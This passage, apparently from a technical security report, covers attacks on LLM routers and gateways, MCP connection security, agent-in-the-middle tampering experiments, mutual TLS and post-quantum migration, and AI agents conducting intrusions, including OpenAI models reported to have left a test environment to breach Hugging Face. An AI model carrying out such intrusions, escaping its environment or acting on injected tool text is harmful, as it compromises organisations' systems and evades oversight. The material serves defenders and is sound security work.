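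The operator still sees some information, including the customer's key for the router, the account and provider, the token usage, and the lengths and timing that make traffic analysis possible. It can also delay or refuse requests. Because the enclave changes nothing, AEGIS can't convert between providers' formats or filter replies, so companies that use a router for either task would have to do it elsewhere.

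Signed responses work with any router, even a hostile one, but only if the provider agrees to sign them. AEGIS works with existing providers but needs an operator willing to run it. A reseller who profits from stolen credentials has no reason to run it, although customers could refuse to use routers without attestation. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues for introducing such protections in phases that each bring an immediate benefit, because users, router operators and providers have different incentives.

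Xie and colleagues also object that a signature at the end of a streamed reply comes too late if the agent has already acted on the beginning. The checking program in sign-c avoids this by holding back each tool call until it has verified the signature.

### Gateways that companies run themselves

A company that runs its own router doesn't have to trust a reseller but has to protect a server that holds its provider keys and handles every conversation in plaintext. LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, shows how this can go wrong.

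On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes and that the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner the project used in its release process. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malicious code stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that many companies use to run their software. Companies using LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its components.

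Liu and colleagues cite this incident as an example of large-scale malicious routing. Code inside a router could rewrite every tool call that passes through it, but the reports of the attack describe stolen credentials, not altered replies.

A second attack succeeded in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a configuration file that the project had accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to a system for running coding agents. Staff removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an access token with full control of the project's GitHub account. They stole two engineers' credentials from GitHub. They then turned off the restrictions on the release process, used one engineer's credentials to start a release and the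 other's to approve it, and published a malicious version on October 21.

That version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. The Docker images were also malicious this time, and the project took almost an hour longer to remove them. EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026) reports a security firm's warning that the code could collect cloud, AI and server credentials and let the attacker run commands remotely.

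Attackers can also break into a gateway through its configuration or flaws in the genuine software. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 internet-accessible LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. Shriki also found a flaw that let anyone open a session with the gateway's MCP service by presenting an arbitrary access token, and another that let a logged-in user take full control of the machine.

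Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, published in August 2026, that exposed the provider keys. A request to the gateway could include settings that changed where the gateway sent it. The software blocked some of these settings but missed others, especially when they were nested inside another field. Anyone with an ordinary gateway key could make the gateway send the company's provider key to a server they controlled. Upgrading fixes the flaw, but a company that doesn't trust everyone who held a gateway key should also replace its provider keys.

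Attackers have already targeted these gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy servers recorded attacks that included credential theft and command execution. According to Torres's *3 flaws exploited* (2026), the security company VulnCheck added LiteLLM flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in late November, based on public reports of attacks.

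Neither of the stronger remedies would fully protect a company whose gateway has been taken over. Signed responses would reveal altered tool calls, and AEGIS would keep the conversations hidden from the compromised host. But AEGIS stores the provider keys on that host, outside the enclave, so an intruder could still steal them and use the models at the company's expense.

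## Securing connections between agents and tools

Even without a router, a company's support agent has to reach the ticket server, the customer database and the billing agent. An outsider who gains access to one of those connections could read customer records or order refunds. How much protection a connection needs depends first on whether it crosses a network.

### Local connections and HTTP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. With stdio, the client starts a program and exchanges lines of text with it through the program's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a single address on a server that runs independently. Two programs on the same machine can also use Streamable HTTP, which creates its own risks.

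| | stdio | HTTP on one machine | HTTP across a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can connect | Normally only the client that started the server | Other local programs, and web pages if the server doesn't check | Anyone who can reach the address |
| Credentials | Taken from the program's environment | Access token, if the server requires one | Access token, if the server requires one |
| Encryption | Not needed | Often none | TLS, if the operator sets it up |
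| Main danger | The server's own code | A service the user doesn't know is open | Interception, false servers, stolen tokens |

A stdio server has no network address for an outsider to attack. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* describes stdio as the default for its tool server, which connects to Vault, the company's software for storing passwords and keys. The server program itself can still be dangerous. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that someone can hide a malicious startup command in a client's configuration, and the client will run it with its own privileges. A client that installs servers with one click must therefore show the user the complete command and wait for approval.

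The HTTP transport changed in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions, so an attacker can't take one over by copying its identifier. A server that has to keep state between requests issues a handle, such as the number of a half-finished refund, and the client returns it as an ordinary argument. Accepting the handle as proof of identity could bring back the old weakness, so the new rules don't allow it, and servers should check that the handle belongs to the user named in the access token.

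Clients must now copy the name of the tool they are calling into an HTTP header, which lets a gateway filter calls without reading the message body. A dishonest client could name a harmless tool in the header and a refund tool in the body. The server must reject requests where the two names differ, but this check doesn't stop a man in the middle on an unprotected link, who can change both.

### How outsiders get in

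Suppose the company runs its database server on plain HTTP because only staff can reach it. Anyone who controls a switch or Wi-Fi access point along the way can read the queries and the customer records. They can also copy the access token and use it to query the database until the token expires. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires HTTPS, which is HTTP over TLS, for the servers that issue access tokens. But MCP authorisation is optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) only recommends authentication. A company can therefore follow the protocol and still run a tool server that accepts requests from anyone who can reach it.

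TLS keeps out an impostor who has no valid certificate for the server's name. It doesn't help when the client is configured with the wrong name, such as when a developer has copied a lookalike address from a web page. The impostor can get a valid certificate for that address and receive everything the agent sends there.

A malicious server can also misuse the login procedure. When a client connects without an access token, the server tells it where to obtain one. The server can give an address inside the company's network, such as the service that hands credentials to cloud machines, and the client will send a request there from behind the firewall. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients refuse private addresses during login and send these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

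In a related attack, called a mix-up attack, the attacker controls one of several authorisation servers that a client uses. When a user approves access at an honest server, the client receives a one-time code to exchange for an access token, and the attacker tricks the client into sending the code to the attacker's server. Clients now have to record which server they sent the user to and reject any response that names a different one. Authorisation servers don't yet have to include their name, however, and clients accept a response without it unless the server has advertised that it sends one. A later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the name mandatory.

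An attacker can use DNS rebinding to reach even a server that listens only on the user's own machine. The user opens a page on the attacker's website. The attacker then changes the site's address record so its name points to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The browser still treats the local server as part of the attacker's website, so a script on the page can send tool calls to the server and read the answers.

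The browser labels each of these requests with the page's origin, and MCP servers must refuse origins they don't recognise. Other programs can leave the label out, so the server also needs authentication. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes a typical setup of MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, that accepted requests from any origin without a login. Any website a developer visited could therefore try to connect. Its proxy also listened on all of the machine's network interfaces, so other people on the same network could reach it. MCP Inspector's developers later added a login token and an origin check.

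### Tampering with messages between agents

An attacker with access to the link between two agents can change the messages sent over it. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The paper assumes that the attacker can read and replace every message sent to one agent in a team, but can't tamper with the other agents or their tools. It also assumes that the attacker knows the team's task but not its structure or models.

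The attacker's own language model reads the intercepted messages, judges how well its previous instructions worked, and writes a new instruction for the victim. He et al. tested this attack on teams of three to six GPT-4o agents built with the frameworks AutoGen and Camel. It made the team refuse to answer 64% to 99% of the time. On programming tasks, it succeeded 73% to 98.5% of the time in getting the team to add a function that scans the user's files. Getting the team to shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer worked 41% to 93% of the time.

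The attack's success depended heavily on when the targeted agent spoke. When three AutoGen agents discussed biology questions freely, tampering with messages to the second speaker changed the answer 44% of the time, while tampering with messages to the last speaker changed it 95% of the time. The attack's wording also mattered, and the least persuasive version changed the answer only 14% of the time when used against the second speaker.

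He et al. also attacked two systems that organise agents like a software company. In MetaGPT, where each agent passes its work to the next without any checks, 76% to 100% of attacks succeeded. In ChatDev, attacks on the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer never succeeded, while attacks on the two agents involved in coding succeeded 45% to 69% of the time. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of every phase, which made it harder to introduce unrelated instructions.

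Agent-in-the-Middle messages are often conspicuous because an agent suddenly receives an order to refuse its task. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed a subtler method called MAST, in which an attacker controls some of the links for a long time and makes small changes over many rounds. A search procedure tries different sequences of changes, and the attacker's model is trained to choose those that move the team of agents furthest from its goal. Each altered message must stay close to the original in meaning and style.

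MAST succeeded 72% to 95% of the time against teams of Llama-3.1-70B agents, across three team structures and six kinds of task. Before training, the same attacker succeeded about a third of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, who fixed the attacker's goals in advance, because MAST chooses its own goal for each task.

Yan and colleagues added a detector, another language model that inspected every message. The MAST attack scored between 67.5% and 82.6% for stealth against it, and Agent-in-the-Middle scored between 12% and 48.5%. If the score is the share of altered messages that the detector misses, and the checks are independent, an attacker with a score of 75% would get four altered messages in a row past it only 32% of the time. A company that stops a task at the first alarm would then catch many of the longer attacks.

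### What encryption changes

Both groups gave their attackers access to the messages, so the success rates measure what happens after an interception, not how often one occurs. Yan and colleagues note that agents built with AutoGen or MetaGPT usually communicate through function calls or between processes on the same machine. Such a system has no network traffic to intercept. Someone who can rewrite a function call already controls the program and has easier ways to do harm.

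If the support and billing agents run on different servers and use TLS correctly, an attacker on the network path can't make these changes. The attacker's chance of success is close to zero, however persuasive the altered text would have been.

The results apply much better where TLS ends before the message reaches the other agent. Companies often put a gateway, message queue or load balancer between their services, and each of these may handle messages in plaintext, as a model router does. An intruder on one of these machines has the access that He and colleagues assumed. So does someone who has taken over the support agent, because they can write its outgoing messages.

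### Mutual TLS, step by step

Ordinary TLS proves the billing agent's identity to the support agent but not the reverse. Mutual TLS adds the missing proof. In the current version of the protocol, TLS 1.3, a connection starts like this:

1. The support agent's harness sends a random number and a fresh public value for the key exchange.
2. The billing agent's server replies with its own. Both sides compute the same secret keys and encrypt everything that follows.
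3. The server sends its certificate and asks the harness for one. It then signs a hash of all the messages so far with its private key.
4. The harness checks the signature, the name and expiry date on the certificate, and whether an authority it trusts issued it.
5. The harness sends its own certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far.
6. The server makes the corresponding checks, usually against the company's own certificate authority, and reads the client's name from the certificate.

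An interceptor can't pass these proofs along. The interceptor would need one connection to the harness and another to the server, each with different random numbers and key-exchange values. The harness's signature covers the messages of its own connection, so the server would reject it on the other.

After the last step, the server has verified that the caller is the support agent. It still has to check whether the support agent may order refunds, because the certificate only identifies the agent. The verification also covers only one connection. If a gateway ends the connection and opens a new one, the billing agent receives the gateway's certificate and has to rely on the gateway to identify the original caller.

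### Workload identity

Mutual TLS requires a certificate and a private key for every program. If a company with hundreds of short-lived agents copied long-lasting keys into the agents' settings, anyone who stole a key could impersonate an agent for months. Workload identity replaces these stored keys with short-lived ones that a program receives while it runs.

SPIFFE, an open standard, defines how to write such an identity. Each program gets a name that combines the company's domain with a label such as "support-agent", and a certificate that contains this name. SPIRE, the standard's reference software, issues the certificates in four steps:

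1. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. When the harness starts, it asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It doesn't present a password.
3. The helper asks the operating system about the caller, such as which user account it runs under and which container it came from, and compares the answers with a list of registered programs.
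4. If they match, the harness receives a private key and a certificate, which by default lasts about an hour. The helper replaces both before they expire.

A thief who copies the key therefore has only a short time to use it. But an intruder who stays on the machine and runs code inside the harness can keep getting new keys, because the helper cannot distinguish the intruder from the support agent.

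The certificate identifies the program, so it is the same for every ticket. The billing agent can't tell from it which customer a request concerns or whether an instruction in a ticket misled the model. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out that the July 2026 revision leaves agent identity, delegation and the authorisation of individual requests outside MCP. Companies have to build these themselves.

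### Tokens for one server or one client

MCP requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it, which stops a malicious ticket server from using its clients' tokens to access the customer database. The rule relies on RFC 8707, an internet standard for naming a token's destination. The client names the server it wants to reach when it asks for permission and again when it collects the token. The authorisation server writes that name into the token, where the tool server can check it. Clients must always send the name, but the restriction works only if the authorisation server supports the standard.

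The Model Context Protocol requires a tool server that calls another service to use a separate token for that call. If the server forwarded the client's token instead, the next service might accept it without identifying the actual caller, and the request would appear in its logs under the wrong program.

These rules don't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was meant for. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. Binding the token to its client gives more protection, because the client must also prove that it holds a private key.

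Two internet standards describe how to bind an access token to the client it was issued to. In RFC 8705, the authorisation server puts a hash of the client's certificate into the token, and the tool server compares it with the certificate on the current mutual TLS connection. If workload identity replaces the certificate every hour, the client also needs a new token every hour. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, works without mutual TLS. The client attaches a short signed message to every request, containing the time, a unique identifier, the web address, the HTTP method and a hash of the token. MCP's authorisation specification does not build on either standard, so the client and the server both need extra support for them.

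DPoP also fits MCP imperfectly. An MCP server has one address and receives every message with the same HTTP method, so the DPoP proofs for a harmless lookup and a large refund are identical apart from the timestamp and unique ID. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so a gateway that decrypts the traffic could change the refund amount without invalidating the proof.

### Signatures that survive relays

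The support agent can protect a refund order from such a gateway by signing the order itself with an HTTP message signature, as defined in RFC 9421. The agent lists the parts it wants to protect, including a hash of the body, and signs them together with a timestamp and a key identifier. Gateways can still add their own headers or forward the message over a new TLS connection without invalidating the signature. The billing agent rejects the order if anyone has changed a protected part.

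If the message passes through a queue that doesn't use HTTP, the sender has to sign its content in a format that doesn't depend on the transport, such as the one RFC 7515 defines for JSON data. With or without HTTP, the signed part should contain a unique number, so that nobody can reuse an old message, and name the recipient, so that an intruder on the relay can't redirect it to a different agent. The relay can still read the message unless the sender also encrypts it for the recipient.

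The following table assumes that the company has set up each measure correctly and checks it at every connection. Workload identity has no row because it supplies the keys for the other measures.

| Measure | Spying or tampering on the network path | False server | Unknown client | Stolen access token | Tampering by a relay | Malicious text from the genuine server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Stops both | Stops it if the client has the right name | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
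| Mutual TLS | Stops both | Same as TLS | Stops it | Thief also needs an accepted certificate | No effect | No effect |
| Token for one server | No effect | Token is useless elsewhere | Stops it | Limits use to one server | No effect | No effect |
| Token bound to one client | No effect | False server can't reuse the token | Stops it | Stops it unless the thief has the key | No effect | No effect |
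| Signed requests and replies | Reveals tampering | Reveals it if the client knows the right key | Stops it | Thief also needs the signing key | Reveals it | No effect |

### A genuine server with a malicious answer

The last column of the table covers the hardest case. Suppose an outside vendor runs the ticket server, and the company uses every measure in the table. The support agent requests the ticket about the double charge, and the request carries a valid token bound to that agent. The right server replies over mutual TLS with a correct signature. The reply contains the ticket, followed by an instruction to refund the customer's last twelve payments.

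Every check succeeds because the checks establish only who sent the reply and whether it arrived unchanged, and the vendor's server did send that line. A customer may have typed it into the ticket, an intruder may have added it to the vendor's database, or the vendor may be dishonest. The signature can't be used to tell which of these happened, although it does later help the company show that the text came from the vendor and not from its own gateway.

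The experiments on tampering are better evidence about a compromised agent or tool server than about attacks on the network. The agents in those tests often acted on malicious text from a source they trusted, and either one could send the same text with a valid signature.

Tool descriptions carry a similar risk. HashiCorp warns that a server can change its tools and their descriptions after a company has approved them, and that a malicious server can override a trusted server's tools when an agent uses both. The harness can defend against the first by storing a hash of each approved description and asking for a new review when the hash changes, and against the second by linking each tool name to the server that offered it. Mutual TLS or signatures make that link reliable. Neither defence works for tool results, because they differ from one call to the next.

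The company can still limit what a misled agent can do. ChatDev's resistance suggests that giving each agent a fixed task helps. If the billing agent accepts only a single charge number and checks the payment records to see whether the company made that charge twice, it can't act on the line about twelve payments. Narrow credentials for each agent limit the damage further.

### Post-quantum encryption

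All of these measures depend on public-key cryptography. TLS uses it to agree on secret keys and sign the handshake, and most connections have long relied on RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both. In 2024 NIST published replacements based on different mathematics: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most internet traffic once the two sides have agreed on keys. Neither result affected systems in use.

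On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Also in December, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies supported the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

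The two companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs to migrate. That assumption is a sensible basis for planning, but it doesn't show which algorithms are weak or what resources an attack would require.

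The announcement also doesn't mean that someone can now read the support agent's TLS connections. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research and may find the same weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

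Key exchange is the more urgent part of the move. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later. If an eavesdropper records the support agent's connection today and breaks the key exchange in five years, they will get the customer's payment records. An access token that expired after an hour will be useless by then, but a password that appeared in a tool result may still work.

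Many TLS programs already offer a hybrid key exchange that combines an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM. The resulting keys depend on both methods, so an attacker has to break both. The usual version adds about 2.3 kilobytes to each new connection, which is small compared with an agent's conversation. It requires TLS 1.3, and *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026) reports that the agency recommends starting the migration by moving off TLS 1.2.

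Replacing signature algorithms can wait a little longer, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the algorithm. But once forgery becomes practical, an attacker could impersonate tool servers, issue false workload identities and sign refund orders. The replacement signatures are also larger, at 3,309 bytes for a common version of ML-DSA compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature, and the difference adds up when a client signs every request.

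The weakness in HAWK shows that newer algorithms can fail too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness depends on being able to swap algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. Workload identity makes swapping easier. Once the company's software supports a new signature algorithm and its programs trust the new certificate authority, the hourly renewals replace every agent's certificate without anyone editing settings. The company then has to make its servers refuse the old algorithm, or an attacker who can forge the old signatures will keep using them.

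## Lateral movement through hosts, networks and credentials

Encryption and authentication keep outsiders off the connections between agents and tools, but they do little against an intruder who already runs code on an authorized machine, because the intruder can use that machine's genuine certificates and keys. From there, the intruder can try to reach other machines.

### Breaking in, gaining power and moving on

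Booz Allen, a US consultancy, scores AI models on how far they get through seven stages of an intrusion: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final objective.

Suppose the company's support agent accepts spreadsheets that customers attach to their tickets, and a separate program, called a worker, runs code to read them. An attack through a spreadsheet might include these four stages:

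| Stage | What the intruder gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A first position inside the company | Code hidden in a spreadsheet runs on the worker |
| Privilege escalation | More power over a system they are already in | The code gets out of the worker's restricted account and controls the whole machine |
| Credential access | Passwords, keys or access tokens | The intruder finds a database password on the machine |
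| Lateral movement | Another system | The intruder logs in to the customer database |

The order of the stages can vary. Booz Allen lists credential access before privilege escalation, but an intruder may have to control a machine before they can read the credentials stored on it. Fixing the spreadsheet reader would prevent only the first stage, and would not stop an intruder who already had the database password.

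### From one worker to several clusters

Companies usually run workers in containers, which separate a program and its files from other programs on the same machine. In a Kubernetes cluster, each machine is called a node. An intruder typically moves through such a system in four steps:

1. The intruder's code runs on a worker and can read whatever credentials the worker holds.
2. The code gains control of the node. Containers on a node usually share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there, or a container with too many privileges, can let a program out.
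3. The intruder collects credentials from the node. These may belong to other containers or to the node itself. They often include cloud credentials, which the provider hands out through a local service so that nobody has to store a password on the machine.
4. The intruder uses the credentials to enter storage, databases or other clusters. Some of those systems hold further credentials, so the last two steps can repeat.

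An intruder can skip the second step if the worker's own credentials already open something valuable.

How far the intruder gets depends heavily on what each credential opens. If every system holds credentials for three new ones, the intruder can reach 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 systems in three rounds of logins, compared with three systems if each holds credentials for only one new system. Real credentials overlap, so 39 is an upper limit for that example.

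### Why agent workers are good starting points

A worker that serves an AI agent often processes files from strangers, runs code and holds credentials for several systems. Many companies try to separate these jobs. A public web server takes input from strangers but normally runs only code that its programmers wrote. A build server, which turns source code into finished software, runs new code and holds powerful credentials, but it should accept code only from staff. By contrast, a data-analysis agent may read a customer's file, write and run a program to process it, and use a stored key to fetch more data, all within one task.

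This combination helps an attacker at each step. They can deliver a file without an account, the worker may run code from it, and the worker's memory may already hold the credentials they need next. The intrusion is also harder to notice than one on a web server, where an unfamiliar script is suspicious, because an agent's worker routinely runs unfamiliar scripts.

Some agents lack one of these properties. A support agent that can only call fixed ticket and payment functions, for example, has no tool for running an attacker's program. An attacker would have to misuse the agent's permissions instead, which doesn't require compromising a machine. Gateways and tool servers are attractive to attackers mainly for the credentials they hold, as the attacks on LiteLLM showed in the case of gateways.

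### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that its users publish, and processes many of the datasets automatically. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an intrusion that closely followed the path above.

A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the processing system: a loader that could run code from a remote source, and a dataset configuration that let an attacker insert code into a template. Each let the attacker run code on a processing worker. The intruder then gained node-level control, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The worker was part of a data pipeline and not an AI agent, but like an agent, it accepted files from strangers, could run code and gave access to credentials.

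AI agents carried out the intrusion, performing many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The system that controlled them kept moving between public online services. The agents were OpenAI's models and had left a test environment, according to *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from SANS ISC, a security training institute's threat-monitoring centre.

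Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The system flagged the compromise after correlating several signals, since no single alert revealed it. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had given the intruder extra time.

Investigators then used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Running it locally also kept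 the log, with the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

The cleanup had to address every step of the intruder's path. Hugging Face closed the two routes for running code, removed the intruder's foothold and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It also revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. It had to replace credentials as well as rebuild nodes because the intruder could otherwise have kept using the old credentials or read the new ones through code left on a node.

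An incomplete cleanup may also help the next intruder. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by using the progress another model had made on the same target.

The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and checked that its published software was clean. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. The company wrote this account within days of the discovery, so it is better evidence about the intruder's path than about the full damage.

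### Unit 42's cases

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has investigated attackers who used agents in a similar way. In the fastest complete intrusion it describes, a human attacker used agents on a company's network and then demanded a ransom. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole operation took less than ten hours.

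The attacker got in through a public API endpoint. Agents then mapped the internal network, searched the company's source code and took root credentials, which give full control of a system. They also started unauthorised runs of the software that builds and releases the company's programs, and obtained the master keys to its cloud AI infrastructure. Keys like these might let an intruder run models at the victim's expense, as in LLMjacking. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page audit of the company's security.

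Cruz and colleagues estimate that the same work would take human operators about two weeks. The agents were at least 8 times as fast if that means ten eight-hour working days, or at least 34 times as fast if it means two weeks around the clock. No human team attacked the same network for comparison, so both figures depend on Unit 42's estimate.

The attacker said in negotiations that they had used frontier models and agent software built for attacks. Unit 42 found traces consistent with this, including parallel calls to several models and structured notes that passed information between agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, compared Unit 42's report with its first version and found that Unit 42 had corrected "ransomware attack" to "ransom attack" a day after publication. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and can halt its operations, whereas this was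 extortion after an intrusion. The ten hours therefore don't include halting a company's operations.

A second investigation, covered in Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), involved Cairn, an open-source framework for running AI agents. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or retrieved data at ten, about half at most. That count includes any unauthorised access, so it doesn't show how often the agents moved from one system to another.

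*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked further campaigns by attackers who handed their intrusions over to agents. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten between July and September. Each began with a web shell, a script that an attacker leaves on a web server to run commands there. In one campaign, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days, exploring the system and mapping the victim's cloud, website and databases. Mapping a database is reconnaissance, and lateral movement begins only when the intruder gets into it.

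The agent in that campaign issued a command every 10.5 seconds on average. When a human was in control, the median time between commands was 23.9 seconds. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that one agent issues commands perhaps two or three times as fast as a person, a much smaller difference than in the ransom case. Much of the time saved in the ransom case may have come from running several agents at once and not stopping between steps. The agent in another campaign stood out more for persistence than for speed. That campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands, or about 670 a day.

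### Tests on simulated networks

Incident reports rarely show how often agents fail, because investigators mostly see attacks that made some progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoids this problem by running the same attack many times on simulated company networks.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI network called The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder network on December 1.

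| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Stronger controls, in a design that security experts reviewed |
| Route for the attacker | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Active defenders | None | None, although some controls were automatic |
| First models to complete it | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a path left open unintentionally. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median cost was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With only 12 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%,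 which would still be very high for an attack with no human help.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview's performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a customer can do with the public versions. The simulated network was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. It also had no cloud systems, so the models never had to follow the path from a worker through a node to other clusters.

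A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI treats this as equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold. The error matters less for judging lateral movement than for judging how easily a model can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

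A bigger limitation is that the test had no active defenders. A model could set off alarms without anyone disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password, so the test can't show whether it would have finished before a security team stopped it. The Hugging Face case, where defenders noticed the intrusion but the agents had already reached several clusters, provides some evidence on this.

AISI also let models look for weaknesses in its own live systems. Several models found and exploited critical, previously unknown flaws, including mistakes in access control and infrastructure configuration. The most capable models combined several flaws to move laterally and reach data they weren't authorised to see. This makes it less likely that the result on Zero Energy was peculiar to an artificial network, though a test approved by the owner still differs from an attack on a company that is trying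 to stop it.

### Old weaknesses found faster

Experts disagree about whether AI agents have changed lateral movement or only made it faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published material supporting both views within eight days.

On November 24, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described agent-driven attacks the agency had seen since September. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agency said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks.

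The incidents largely fit this description. The ransom case needed no newly discovered flaw, and eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) calls its methods not especially novel. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. SANS ISC considers the techniques used at Hugging Face mundane and only the autonomy new, and says that exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack once the attacker's code was running.

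On December 1, the day of the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency told companies to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The first statement describes what attackers were doing in the autumn, often with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The second concerns what the strongest models can do without safeguards. On Zero Energy, the two successful models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. So "nothing new" is a fair summary of the attacks the NCSC had seen, but a poor guide to those a company may face next year. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models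 lagged the best models by six to ten months, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI warns that this trend doesn't show whether open models will match the more recent advances.

Even without new techniques, persistent agents can find weaknesses that a company could once count on most intruders missing. Suppose one in 500 files on an internal network contains a working password. An intruder who reads 50 random files before giving up has about a 10% chance of finding one, while an agent that reads 2,000 has about a 98% chance. Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

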